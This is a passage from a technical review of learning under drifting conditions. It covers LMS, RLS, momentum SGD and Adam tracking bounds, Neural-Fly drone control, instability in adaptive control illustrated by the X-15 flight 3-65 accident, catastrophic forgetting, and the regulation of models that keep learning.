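The combined error is the root mean square of lag and noise, and it is smallest when the factor is about 0.93. As with a window, the best value depends on how fast the sensor drifts. If the drift stopped, 0.99 would be better than 0.93. Unlike a window, exponential forgetting requires the learner to store only its latest estimate and no past records.

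### Models with several inputs

The offset might depend on temperature and humidity. Write the inputs at step $k$ as a vector $\varphi_k$ and their unknown, slowly changing coefficients as $\theta_k$, so that $y_{k+1} = \varphi_k^\top\theta_k + e_{k+1}$, where $e_{k+1}$ is noise. Least mean squares (LMS) adjusts the coefficients in the direction that reduces the latest error:

$$\hat\theta_{k+1} = \hat\theta_k + \eta\,\frac{\varphi_k}{\delta + \|\varphi_k\|^2}\,\big(y_{k+1} - \varphi_k^\top\hat\theta_k\big).$$

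Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a single input that always equals 1 and $\delta = 0$, this update is the forgetting rule above with $\lambda = 1-\eta$.

Recursive least squares (RLS) instead finds the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of all past squared errors, $\sum_i \lambda^{k-i}(y_{i+1} - \varphi_i^\top\theta)^2$. It updates the coefficients at each step without storing past records, but it must keep a matrix that describes how the inputs have varied. For $d$ coefficients, RLS needs about $d^2$ operations per step, compared with $d$ for LMS. The extra computation is worthwhile when inputs are correlated. If temperature and humidity usually rise together, so that their difference varies only a tenth as much as their sum, LMS learns the effect of the difference roughly a hundred times more slowly than that of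 the sum. RLS learns both at about the same speed.

Neither method can learn the effect of an input that never changes. Theorems about tracking therefore require excitation, meaning that the inputs vary enough to reveal every coefficient. Jin, Zheng and Guo (2026), in *Momentum LMS Theory beyond Stationarity*, assume a fairly weak version. Their condition is that, given everything that has happened so far, the next block of $h$ steps is expected to include some variation in every direction. This allows the readings to be dependent, their distribution to change, and a controller's actions to influence them.

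A model can predict well without excitation. If a pump always runs at the same load, the model can't learn the effect of load from the data, but an error in the load coefficient doesn't harm its predictions until the load changes. Jin and colleagues prove a bound on average prediction error without an excitation condition, provided the inputs are bounded and the learner keeps its coefficients within known limits.

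### Momentum after a shift

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) extends LMS to other models and loss functions. Engineers often add momentum, which repeats a fraction $\beta$ of the previous change:

$$\hat\theta_{k+1} = \hat\theta_k + \text{new correction} + \beta\,(\hat\theta_k - \hat\theta_{k-1}).$$

Momentum smooths noisy corrections, but it also keeps the estimate moving when it should stop. Suppose an estimate has been rising by 0.01 a step and the drift suddenly ends. Without new corrections, the estimate would rise another 0.09 with momentum of 0.9, and another 0.99 with momentum of 0.99.

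Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, analyse this lag. They assume that the expected loss at every step has a curvature between $\mu > 0$ and $L$. If the best parameters typically move by $\Delta$ per step and the gradients have noise $\sigma$, the long-run squared error of plain SGD is at most of order

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\eta^2\mu^2} + \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

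A larger step reduces the drift term and increases the noise term, just as a smaller forgetting factor does. Momentum multiplies the noise term by $1/(1-\beta)$. The proof also limits the step size to $\mu(1-\beta)^2/4L^2$. With $\mu = L = 1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the limit is 0.0025, compared with 1 for plain SGD, and steps this small make the learner slow to follow drift. Sahu and colleagues also prove a lower bound for methods with similarly restricted steps. After a shift, the worst-case lag lasts on the order of $(L/\mu)/(1-\beta)$ steps, a period they call the inertia window.

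In their main experiment, each method tracked 100 parameters that moved in random directions. They concluded that plain SGD was usually more robust. But they compared methods at the same nominal step size, $\eta$. With momentum, when successive corrections point the same way, each one eventually moves the estimate by $1/(1-\beta)$ times its original size, so the table below includes the effective step size, $\eta/(1-\beta)$. The SGD figures are averages of the repeated entries in the paper's results.

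| Method | Step size | Momentum | Effective step | Error, low noise | Error, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.38 |
| With momentum | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| SGD | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 4.14 |
| With momentum | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 4.02 |
| With momentum | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 3.90 |
| With momentum | 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 5.17 | 40.67 |

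At an effective step of 0.10, the methods perform almost identically. The tenfold deterioration in the last row comes with an effective step ten times larger, so the experiment is good evidence against adding momentum without reducing the step size, but weak evidence against momentum itself. The lower bound doesn't settle the matter either, because Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that the step limit in their upper bounds can be conservative in practice.

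They also suggest resetting the momentum to zero when new gradients keep conflicting with the stored direction of movement. This would discard the outdated part of the update after a shift, but they leave it to future research to prove that the method works.

Jin and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about momentum in LMS, but their guarantee covers only momentum that is small in proportion to the step size. Within that range, momentum affects only the constants in the tracking bound, so the theorem shows that small momentum is safe but doesn't show that it helps.

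Their experiments do show a small gain. On 30 speech recordings with moderate airport noise, momentum increased the average improvement in signal-to-noise ratio from 7.86 to 7.91 decibels. The standard deviation of the improvement across recordings was about 1.5 decibels. Both versions had a nominal step of 0.25, but momentum of 0.15 raised the effective step to 0.29, which may account for some of the gain. RLS, with a forgetting factor of 0.999, improved the ratio by only 3.92 decibels, though it might have done better with a shorter memory.

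### Adam on drifting data

Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers for neural networks, applies exponential forgetting twice. It keeps a moving average $a_k$ of each parameter's gradient $g_k$ and a moving average $s_k$ of its square, then divides one by the square root of the other:

$$a_k = \beta_1 a_{k-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_k, \qquad s_k = \beta_2 s_{k-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_k^2, \qquad \hat\theta_{k+1} = \hat\theta_k - \eta\,\frac{a_k}{\sqrt{s_k}+c}.$$

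The constant $c$ prevents division by zero. The division gives each parameter its own step size, which is useful when some inputs have much larger values than others.

Zheng, Jin and Guo (2026), in *Analysis of Adam Algorithms for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, prove tracking bounds for Adam without assuming i.i.d. data. They require bounded inputs and gradients, true parameters that stay within a known region, and a block-by-block excitation condition. The loss needn't be convex, but on average its gradient must point away from the true parameters. When $\beta_1$ is near 0 and $\beta_2$ is near 1, the long-run squared error is at most of order

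$$\eta^2 + \eta\sigma^2 + \frac{\Delta}{\eta}.$$

Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend a small $\beta_1$ and a $\beta_2$ close to 1. The usual default for $\beta_1$ is 0.9, so following this advice would make the direction of Adam's updates depend much less on past gradients. Sahu and colleagues similarly warn about large momentum.

They tested the advice on air-quality data, using a linear model that learned continuously from the sensor stream. It predicted the next carbon monoxide reading from the previous twelve, the time of day and other sensors' measurements. Values of $\beta_2$ of at least 0.999 gave the lowest average error for every $\beta_1$ they tried, while a large $\beta_1$ made predictions worse. This supports the recommendation, although the theorem doesn't cover the experiment. The paper's explicit recipe for a valid step size keeps $\eta$ below a multiple of $c$, but the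 experiment used step sizes of 0.001 or larger with $c = 10^{-8}$.

The theorem also gives little reason to prefer Adam to simpler methods. Its bound is best as $\beta_1$ approaches 0 and $\beta_2$ approaches 1, the values at which Adam becomes LMS. For slow drift, the bound is also weaker than the one for plain SGD. With $\Delta = 0.0001$, $\sigma = \mu = 1$ and the best step sizes, the bounds are on the order of 0.01 for Adam and 0.002 for SGD. Adam's bound does rest on a weaker assumption about the data. For SGD, Sahu and colleagues assume that every new record is expected to carry information about every parameter, while for Adam, Zheng and colleagues assume this only over a block of records. The weaker assumption is more realistic for a machine whose next reading is nearly determined by its current state.

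### Offline training with online correction

A model that starts from nothing after deployment makes large errors at first, and a large model has too many parameters to relearn from a short stream. Engineers can instead train most of the model beforehand and leave a small part to adjust in use. Li and Guo (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction Theory Combining Offline and Online Learning*, analyse this arrangement for systems of the form

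$$y_{t+1} = \beta_t^\top\phi(\alpha, x_t) + w_{t+1}.$$

The parameters $\alpha$ describe physics that all the systems share, and the coefficients $\beta_t$ describe current conditions. In the offline stage, the learner estimates $\alpha$ from logs recorded under known conditions. In the online stage, it keeps $\alpha$ fixed and updates its estimate of $\beta_t$ with LMS. The theory requires separate logs to be independent, though readings within a log can depend on one another. It also assumes that disturbances are bounded and, most importantly, that $\alpha$ is the same in the old systems and the new one.

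Their bound on prediction error separates the errors that each stage can reduce. With $N$ training logs of length $T$, the error from limited offline data falls roughly as $\ln(NT)/(NT)$ if dependence on the past fades quickly. Drift in $\beta_t$ adds an error proportional to how far it typically moves per step, which more offline data can't reduce. Another term depends on how much the readings differ between training and use, and may remain however long the logs are. Because the general bound allows any limited disturbance, its noise term is more than four times the average squared disturbance, so the bound can't guarantee near-perfect predictions.

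The theory also explains why training under several conditions helps. Suppose two training conditions have coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any new pair of coefficients is a weighted sum of these, so the errors in the shared features during training limit the errors under new conditions. This limit is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.5 for new coefficients of (0.5, 0.5) but 13 for (3, 2). Conditions far outside the training range can therefore magnify small errors in the features. If both training conditions had coefficients (1, 0), the training errors would not limit the errors under a new condition with (0, 1).

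### Combining several models

Li and Guo reduce the early errors by running an ensemble, several copies of the online stage that start from different initial coefficients. The ensemble's prediction is a weighted average of the copies' predictions, and each copy's weight is proportional to $e^{-\rho \times \text{total past loss}}$. With $N$ copies and equal initial weights, the ensemble's average squared error over $T$ steps exceeds that of the best copy by at most $\ln N/(\rho T)$. If prediction errors never exceed 2 units, $\rho = 0.1$ is small enough for this bound to hold, and the excess for ten copies over 1,000 steps is at most 0.023.

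Weights based on total loss can be slow to change. Suppose one fixed model has a squared error 0.5 lower than another's for 1,000 steps, and the advantage then reverses. The second model needs another 1,000 steps to match the first's total loss. This is less of a problem for Li and Guo's copies because they all continue to adapt. An ensemble can also discount old losses with a forgetting factor.

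*Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than a hundred studies and concludes that adaptive ensembles consistently outperform fixed models when the data drifts. It also notes a lack of standard benchmarks for comparing methods across fields, so the finding doesn't show which ensemble is best for a particular machine.

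Researchers usually evaluate online learners by having the model predict each record's outcome before training on that record. This tests the model on all the data, but never on a record it has already trained on. The method usually assumes that each outcome arrives before the next prediction, so a test of the pump monitor should include the week's delay before outcomes arrive.

### Reusing data when old conditions return

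Forgetting is wasteful if a machine returns to earlier conditions, as a pump does when it alternates between idling and full load. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) studies a simple version of this problem, in which the average of a noisy signal switches $S$ times among $M$ recurring values.

An estimate from $n$ readings has an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise in one reading. Over a segment of $n$ readings, these errors add up to order $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. A learner that starts over after each of $S$ equally spaced changes has a total error of order $\sigma\sqrt{ST}$ over $T$ steps. If the same $M$ values kept recurring and the learner could match every reading to the right one, it could reuse its earlier estimates, and the total would be of order $\sigma\sqrt{MT}$. For 10,000 readings, 100 changes and four recurring values,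 these totals are $1{,}000\sigma$ and $200\sigma$.

A real learner has to work out when the signal changed and which earlier periods match the present. It detects each change late and may miss short periods, so it assigns some readings to the wrong mode. Suppose a stored block contains 95 readings from a mode that averages 80 °C and five from a mode that averages 90 °C. Its expected average is 80.5 °C, a bias of 0.5 °C. With noise of 5 °C per reading, the block's average also has a random error of 0.5 °C. Combining 25 similar blocks reduces the random error to 0.1 °C but leaves the bias unchanged.

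Reusing more old data therefore reduces error up to a point, then increases it. Gafni and colleagues' algorithm limits the cumulative influence of each old block, and its total error is lowest at an intermediate limit. It uses odd-numbered readings to detect changes and choose matching blocks, and even-numbered readings to make the estimate. This prevents the same chance fluctuation from both causing a block to be selected and distorting the resulting prediction.

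The algorithm matches the ideal total of $\sigma\sqrt{MT}$, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of changes is at most about $\sqrt{T}$. Gafni and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid an error of order $(\sigma^2/\Delta_{\min})\,S\ln(T/S)$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap between two recurring values. In the example above, this is about $460\sigma$ if the gap is $\sigma$. Ignoring constants, that is less than half the error from starting afresh but more than twice the error from perfect reuse. The proof assumes independent noise, and correlated sensor readings would make both detection and matching harder.

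### Adapting without outcomes

All these methods need outcomes, whereas test-time adaptation updates a model using only the new inputs. A common approach rescales those inputs so that their average and spread match the training data. If the pump's replacement sensor reads 1.5 mm/s too low, adding 1.5 mm/s to every reading removes the error.

The same rescaling can hide a real warning. Suppose wear raises the pump's average vibration from 2 to 5 mm/s. Rescaling would subtract 3 from every reading, so the model would receive a dangerous 7 mm/s as 4. The readings alone don't show whether the sensor or the pump has changed. In the gas-sensor experiments by Kim and colleagues, adaptation without labels brought no improvement.

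### Learning the wind in flight

Online learning can also improve control, provided the update is fast enough for the machine. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, built a drone controller with the same two-stage structure that Li and Guo later analysed. It predicts the unexplained aerodynamic force on the drone as

$$\hat f = \phi(x)\,\hat a.$$

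A neural network $\phi$ computes features from the drone's velocity, tilt and motor commands. The coefficients $\hat a$ describe the current wind. The network stays fixed during flight, and only the coefficients change.

O'Connell and colleagues collected training data by flying a 2.6-kilogram drone along a random path for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from 0 to 22 km/h (6.1 m/s). The flights produced 12 minutes of data, or 36,000 records. The drone tilts differently in different winds, so a network could learn to infer the wind from the tilt and fail in any wind outside the training set. To discourage this, the researchers trained a second network to predict the wind from the main network's features, and penalised the main network when the prediction was right. This moved information about the wind out of the features and into the coefficients.

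During flight, the controller adjusts the coefficients using both the gap between predicted and measured force and the drone's distance from its planned path. The calculation takes about 10 milliseconds on a small onboard computer, fast enough to update 50 times a second. O'Connell and colleagues proved that the controlled drone is exponentially stable, even if the flight path doesn't exercise every coefficient.

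They tested the drone on a figure-of-eight course 2.5 metres wide, which it had to complete in 6.28 seconds. The simplest baseline was a conventional nonlinear controller that slowly corrects persistent errors. Two stronger baselines, incremental nonlinear dynamics inversion (INDI) and L1 adaptive control, estimate the missing force directly, without a learned model of it. The table gives the drone's average distance from the planned path over six laps, in centimetres.

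| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Neural-Fly without learned features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly with features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
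| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The learned features matter most in varying wind, where they cut the error from 12.1 to 6.9 cm. Without them, a controller has to keep re-estimating the force as the drone turns, so its estimate always lags slightly. With them, the controller can predict how a turn will change the force and only has to track the wind. Features learned on a different, 1.4-kilogram drone worked nearly as well, which suggests that the network captured some aerodynamics common to both drones.

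Neural-Fly's advantage over INDI shrinks from 54% in still air to 14% at 12.1 m/s, about twice the strongest wind in training. This is consistent with Li and Guo's result that feature errors grow when new conditions lie far outside the training range, although their theorem concerns prediction, not control.

The indoor tests also relied on twelve infrared cameras to locate the drone. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and winds up to 17 km/h, the average error was 7.5 cm, which is still precise but about twice the indoor error at a similar wind speed. The tests don't show whether wind coefficients could compensate for a different kind of change, such as a chipped propeller.

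### Planning when the rules change

Neural-Fly follows a given path, but a machine that plans its own actions also has to predict their consequences several steps ahead. The standard framework is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward $R(s,a)$. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high total reward.

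Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, explains that standard algorithms are proven to converge only if $P$ and $R$ never change. A non-stationary Markov decision process drops this condition. The states and actions stay the same, but the rules switch at times $T_1 < T_2 < \dots$, so that

$$P(s_{t+1}=s' \mid s_t=s,\, a_t=a) = P_k(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{for } T_k \le t < T_{k+1},$$

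with $T_0 = 0$ and a reward function $R_k$ for each period. If the first switch never comes, this is an ordinary decision process. At the other extreme, the rules change at every step. Padakandla's example is a traffic signal that chooses how long each lane has a green light. The same choice leads to different queues at rush hour and at midnight because cars arrive at different rates. If neighbouring signals are also learning, their changing behaviour alters the arrival rates too.

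Old experience can mislead a planner for a long time. Suppose a delivery drone can fly through a narrow gap in one minute or around a building in five, and a failed attempt at the gap adds 100 minutes. The gap is faster on average if the chance of failure is below 4%. In calm weather the drone has made 1,000 attempts and failed ten times. Then the wind rises and the true chance of failure becomes 30%. If the planner gives all its experience equal weight, its estimate rises above 4% only after about 116 more attempts, about 35 of which fail. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, this takes about 11 more attempts, about three of which fail.

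Planning further ahead makes the error worse. A planner that still assumes a 1% chance of failure per trip calculates a 90% chance that ten successive trips through the gap will all succeed, when the true chance is about 3%. More computation doesn't help, because the planner would only examine more futures using the same wrong estimate.

After switching to the longer route, the planner no longer collects data on the gap, so it can't learn that the wind has dropped unless it risks another attempt or measures the wind directly. Padakandla also describes catastrophic forgetting, in which a learner loses a policy for old conditions while adapting to new ones. Keeping a separate model for each set of conditions avoids this, but the planner then has to recognise which model applies, as in the data-reuse problem.

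Knowing the current rules perfectly may not be enough to choose the best action, because the rules can change. If the wind is forecast to rise in ten minutes, the drone may need to fly through the gap now or wait until tomorrow, even though its position and the present wind are the same as on any calm day. The best action then depends on the time as well as the state, so the planner has to search a much larger set of policies.

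## When does continued learning make a physical system less safe?

A controller that learns something wrong can wreck the machine before later data correct the error, whereas the same kind of error in a forecasting model makes its forecasts worse until later data correct it. Engineers know this danger from adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own parameters during operation.

### Learning during quiet periods

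Suppose a pump's pressure responds to its motor speed according to $y = \theta\varphi + e$, where $\varphi$ is the speed's deviation from its usual value, $y$ is the resulting change in pressure and $e$ is noise. The true $\theta$ is 2. The controller estimates it by recursive least squares with a forgetting factor of 0.99, which for one parameter is

$$I_k = 0.99\,I_{k-1} + \varphi_k^2, \qquad \hat\theta_k = \hat\theta_{k-1} + \frac{\varphi_k}{I_k}\,(y_k - \varphi_k\hat\theta_{k-1}).$$

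$I_k$ measures how much information about $\theta$ the learner retains. If the speed varies by one unit at every step, $I_k$ settles at 100. One unit of noise at a step where the speed changes by 0.1 then moves the estimate by only 0.001.

If the pump then runs at constant speed for 1,000 steps, the estimate stays at 2, but forgetting shrinks $I_k$ to about 0.004. When the speed next changes by 0.1, one unit of noise moves the estimate by 7. If the noise is negative, the estimate falls from 2 to −5, and the controller will slow the motor when the pressure is too low.

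Persistent excitation, a stricter version of the excitation condition in the tracking theorems, rules this out. It requires every block of $h$ steps to contain at least a fixed amount of variation, $\sum\varphi_i^2 \ge c > 0$. I.i.d. inputs from a varied distribution would almost always provide enough variation, but a good controller removes it by holding the machine steady. Engineers can add small deliberate speed changes, which cause some extra wear and energy use, or stop the forgetting while the inputs vary little.

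### Dynamics missing from the model

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the machine's relative degree, roughly the number of stages of lag between a command and its effect. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) objected that every real machine has fast dynamics that its model omits and faces disturbances that no designer can entirely prevent.

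The machine in their main simulations shows the problem with a single parameter. The designer's model is $dy/dt = -y + 2u$, but the real machine has two extra lags of about a fifteenth of a second each. Suppose the target is zero and the controller sends the command $u = -Km$, where $m$ is the measured output. In the model, a larger gain $K$ always brings the output back faster. For the real machine, a standard stability calculation gives an upper limit on $K$ of about 17. Above that limit, the output oscillates about 2.6 times a second, with growing swings.

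With a target of zero, the adaptation rule reduces to

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = m^2.$$

It raises $K$ as long as the measurement differs from zero. If a constant disturbance adds $d$ to the measurement, the settled value is $m = d/(1+2K)$. No value of $K$ makes this zero, so $K$ keeps rising. If we treat the output as settled throughout, $K$ rises from 0.65 to the limit in roughly $7{,}200/d^2$ seconds, which is about 13 minutes for $d = 3$ and 22 hours for $d = 0.3$.

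For $d = 3$, the measured error shrinks from 1.3 to 0.09 as the machine approaches the limit. A monitor that tracked only the error would show steady improvement until shortly before the machine became unstable. When Rohrs and colleagues simulated this case, the output also seemed settled for a long time while the gain grew.

In another test, with a constant target and a disturbance oscillating at 8 radians per second, the output appeared steady while the feedback gain drifted until the system became unstable. An oscillating target alone was enough to destabilise the system at 16.1 radians per second, because the machine's response lags by half a cycle at that frequency and corrections reinforce the error. Extra excitation is therefore useful only at frequencies where the model is accurate.

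Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". They proved that the adaptation mechanism can amplify an error without limit, but their explanation of how this destabilises the machine was partly heuristic and relied on simulations. Their conclusion is convincing for the algorithms they studied, which had no effective limit on parameter drift, but it doesn't rule out adaptive control with such limits. When a journal published the paper (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), the editor wrote that it had "spurred much discussion" and introduced a commentary by control theorist Karl Åström.

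### The loss of an X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA flew to the edge of space. Only the third aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. It adjusted its gains by a fixed rule rather than learning from data. The gains set how far the control surfaces moved in response to an error in the aircraft's rotation.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the aircraft's controller adjusted its gains. It raised each gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, and was designed to hold it there. In thin air the control surfaces had little effect, so the gains rose to their maximum. As the aircraft re-entered denser air, the gains had to fall quickly.

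This worked well on most of the 65 flights. The system damped oscillations earlier during re-entry than the fixed-gain system in the other two aircraft, and NASA considered it superior for flights out of the atmosphere. But on two flights, large signals saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation that the gain changer was supposed to detect. The gain rose past the stable limit, and the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

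On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took off on X-15 flight 3-65, which ended in an accident. An Air Force–NASA board investigated it, and *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reviewed it again for NASA. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives the timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 separates from its B-52 carrier at 45,000 feet |
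| 10:31:07 | Arcing in an experiment's motor disturbs the electrical system for almost three minutes |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:31:40 | Adams begins a wing-rocking manoeuvre, and the nose starts to drift right |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the small attitude rockets |
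| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells Adams the aircraft is in "real good shape" |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The adaptive controller begins driving the control surfaces back and forth at full speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

Adams died after losing control of the X-15 at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014, *The X-15 3-65 Accident*). He had a heavy workload, no reliable controls during the electrical disturbance and no backup source of reliable flight data at high altitude. He had also set the main attitude display to the less usual of its two modes, and the evidence suggests that he later responded as if it were in the normal one.

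According to Barshi and colleagues, the electrical disturbance triggered the accident. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment, and ground control didn't abort the mission despite clear signs of malfunction. But Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to loads that arose when the adaptive controller made the control surfaces oscillate. The oscillations would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the controller when he switched to manual control of the rockets.

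Adaptation therefore seems to have caused the break-up of an aircraft that might otherwise have recovered, and it may also have contributed to the spin. The controller engaged the attitude rockets according to its gains, and NASA describes a case in which electrical noise lowered the gains so far that the pilot switched to manual rockets. On flight 3-65, the rockets worked only intermittently during the wing-rocking manoeuvre.

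Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, assuming that one control surface suddenly lost 80% of its effectiveness. With the original controller, the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading and spun, and the controller's gains oscillated, but the aircraft completed the flight with a modern adaptive controller. This is good evidence that the newer design can handle that fault. It doesn't justify their statement that every X-15 flight would have been safe with modern controllers, because the simulation left out the confusing display and the pilot's decisions.

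### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Neural networks that keep learning also tend to forget old conditions (catastrophic forgetting) and to become less able to learn new ones (loss of plasticity). In 2019, Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias demonstrated the forgetting by training a network on handwritten 0s and 1s, then on 2s and 3s, and so on up to 8s and 9s. Afterwards it identified only about 20% of all digits correctly, roughly the share that were 8s and 9s. A network trained on all ten digits together scored 98%.

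Accuracy rose to about 87% when the researchers specified which pair of digits each image came from, so forgetting does less harm when the system has information about its current conditions. Mixing generated examples of earlier digits into later training raised accuracy to about 91% without that information. A machine could similarly be retrained on its old records, provided they are still correct.

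Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn new things. In work published in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a sequence of 2,000 tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% on the last task, about the same as a simple linear model's. The researchers largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a few little-used units. They set each reset unit's outgoing connections to zero so that the reset didn't immediately change the network's output.

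Larger models can still forget what they learned earlier. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) cites 2025 experiments in which fine-tuning large time-series models on one dataset after another made them substantially worse on the earlier ones. It adds that the outcome depends on the data, the model's capacity and the update method. Neural-Fly protects its network from forgetting by keeping it fixed and adapting only a few coefficients.

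### One model or several?

Spotorno and colleagues argue that safety-critical machines should have a separate model for each operating regime instead of one model that keeps adapting. Engineers would test each model within its regime and then freeze it. During operation, a selector would choose or blend the models, and a monitor would switch to a backup controller if no model fitted the data. A new regime would get a new model, leaving the old ones unchanged.

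Updating a model can invalidate earlier safety tests as well as reduce its accuracy. If a car uses the same parameters for all road conditions, an update for icy roads can change how it brakes on dry ones, so engineers may have to repeat the dry-road tests. With a separate model for each condition, the dry-road model would stay the same, but engineers would still need to run new tests on the selector that chooses between models.

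The design can fail even if every model is good. To avoid an obstacle, one model might steer 10° left and another 10° right. Both commands are safe, but their average goes straight into the obstacle. Frequent switching can also destabilise a machine that is stable under each controller alone. Suppose each controller shrinks a measure of the error at a rate $\alpha$, and each switch can multiply that measure by up to $\mu$. A standard condition for stability is that the average time between switches exceeds

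$$\frac{\ln\mu}{\alpha}.$$

For $\mu = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ per second, this is 16 seconds, which is too long for a car on patchy ice.

The number of regimes is another difficulty. Ten loads, five levels of wear and four temperature ranges make 200 combinations. If a factory trained a separate model for each combination and collected 1,000 pump records a week, each model would get an average of five records a week. The paper limits its claim to machines whose conditions a finite set of models can cover, and says engineers must test whether this is practical.

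Spotorno and colleagues propose tests but report no experiments of their own, and they acknowledge that a single frozen model with a reliable backup controller may be better. The proposal seems most promising for a machine with a few distinct, recurring modes, such as a pump that alternates between idling and full load. Its advantage over one well-tested model is unproven when a machine wears gradually.

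### Freezing the model between releases

A company can also forbid learning in the field. It freezes the model, monitors it, retrains a copy offline, tests the copy and releases it as a new version. The evidence from testing then applies to the model that customers use. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one trial in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. If the model changes every day, they can count earlier trials only by showing that the changes since then were harmless.

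Cabrera Martin and colleagues list lower maintenance as an advantage of models that keep learning, because such models need fewer manual updates. The advantage is smaller for safety-critical equipment if someone still has to verify every automatic update.

The main drawback of freezing a model is delay. Suppose a company collects records for 30 days, spends 14 days on training and tests, and uses each version for 30 days. Just before its replacement arrives, the model relies on records that are 59 days old on average. Over 59 days, a sensor that loses 2% of its original sensitivity a month loses nearly 4%. Some changes require a response in less than a minute. Bulusu notes that a new payload changes how a drone responds to its controls and can make it unstable if its control settings stay the same.

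A release can also introduce a fault or fail to fix one, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed. Companies can reduce this risk by first running the new model in the background, where it makes predictions but doesn't control anything. For a controller, this test has the same weakness as behaviour cloning, because the data come from situations the old controller reached. Companies still need a limited trial with the new controller in control and a quick way to restore the old version.

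The EU AI Act generally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system's later inputs.

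These rules cover AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic management or in water, gas, heating or electricity supply. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under separate approval laws. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the infrastructure systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the current consolidated text may give a later date.

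### Keeping adaptation within a safe range

The gain example from Rohrs and colleagues suggests two simple safeguards. One is a dead zone, which stops adaptation when the error is small. If the controller holds $K$ constant whenever the measured error is below 0.2, a disturbance of 3 can raise the gain only to 7, well below the limit of 17. But a disturbance above about 7 would still make the machine unstable, so the designer needs to know how large disturbances can be.

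The other safeguard is projection, which keeps parameters inside a fixed boundary. In the example, the controller could adapt its gain freely up to 10 but no further. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth form of projection to prove robustness to dynamics missing from the model. Their proof covers linear machines that don't change over time and whose full state the controller can measure.

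An adaptive controller needs separate protection against actuator saturation, as the X-15 showed. When an actuator reaches its limit, the machine can't follow the command, and the controller may respond to the resulting error by changing parameters that were correct. Dydek and colleagues designed a controller that uses the known actuator limits to calculate how much of the error comes from saturation, and adapts only to the rest.

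A monitor can also hand control to a backup if adaptation goes wrong, but it should check the parameters as well as the errors, because the errors kept shrinking in the gain example. It must act quickly. On flight 3-65, only 17 seconds passed between the start of the oscillations and the break-up.

All these limits depend on the machine the engineers calculated them for. If wear doubled the extra lags in the gain example, the highest stable gain would fall from 17 to about 9.6, and a controller capped at a gain of 10 could become unstable within its approved range.

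## Can a model be designed in advance for change?

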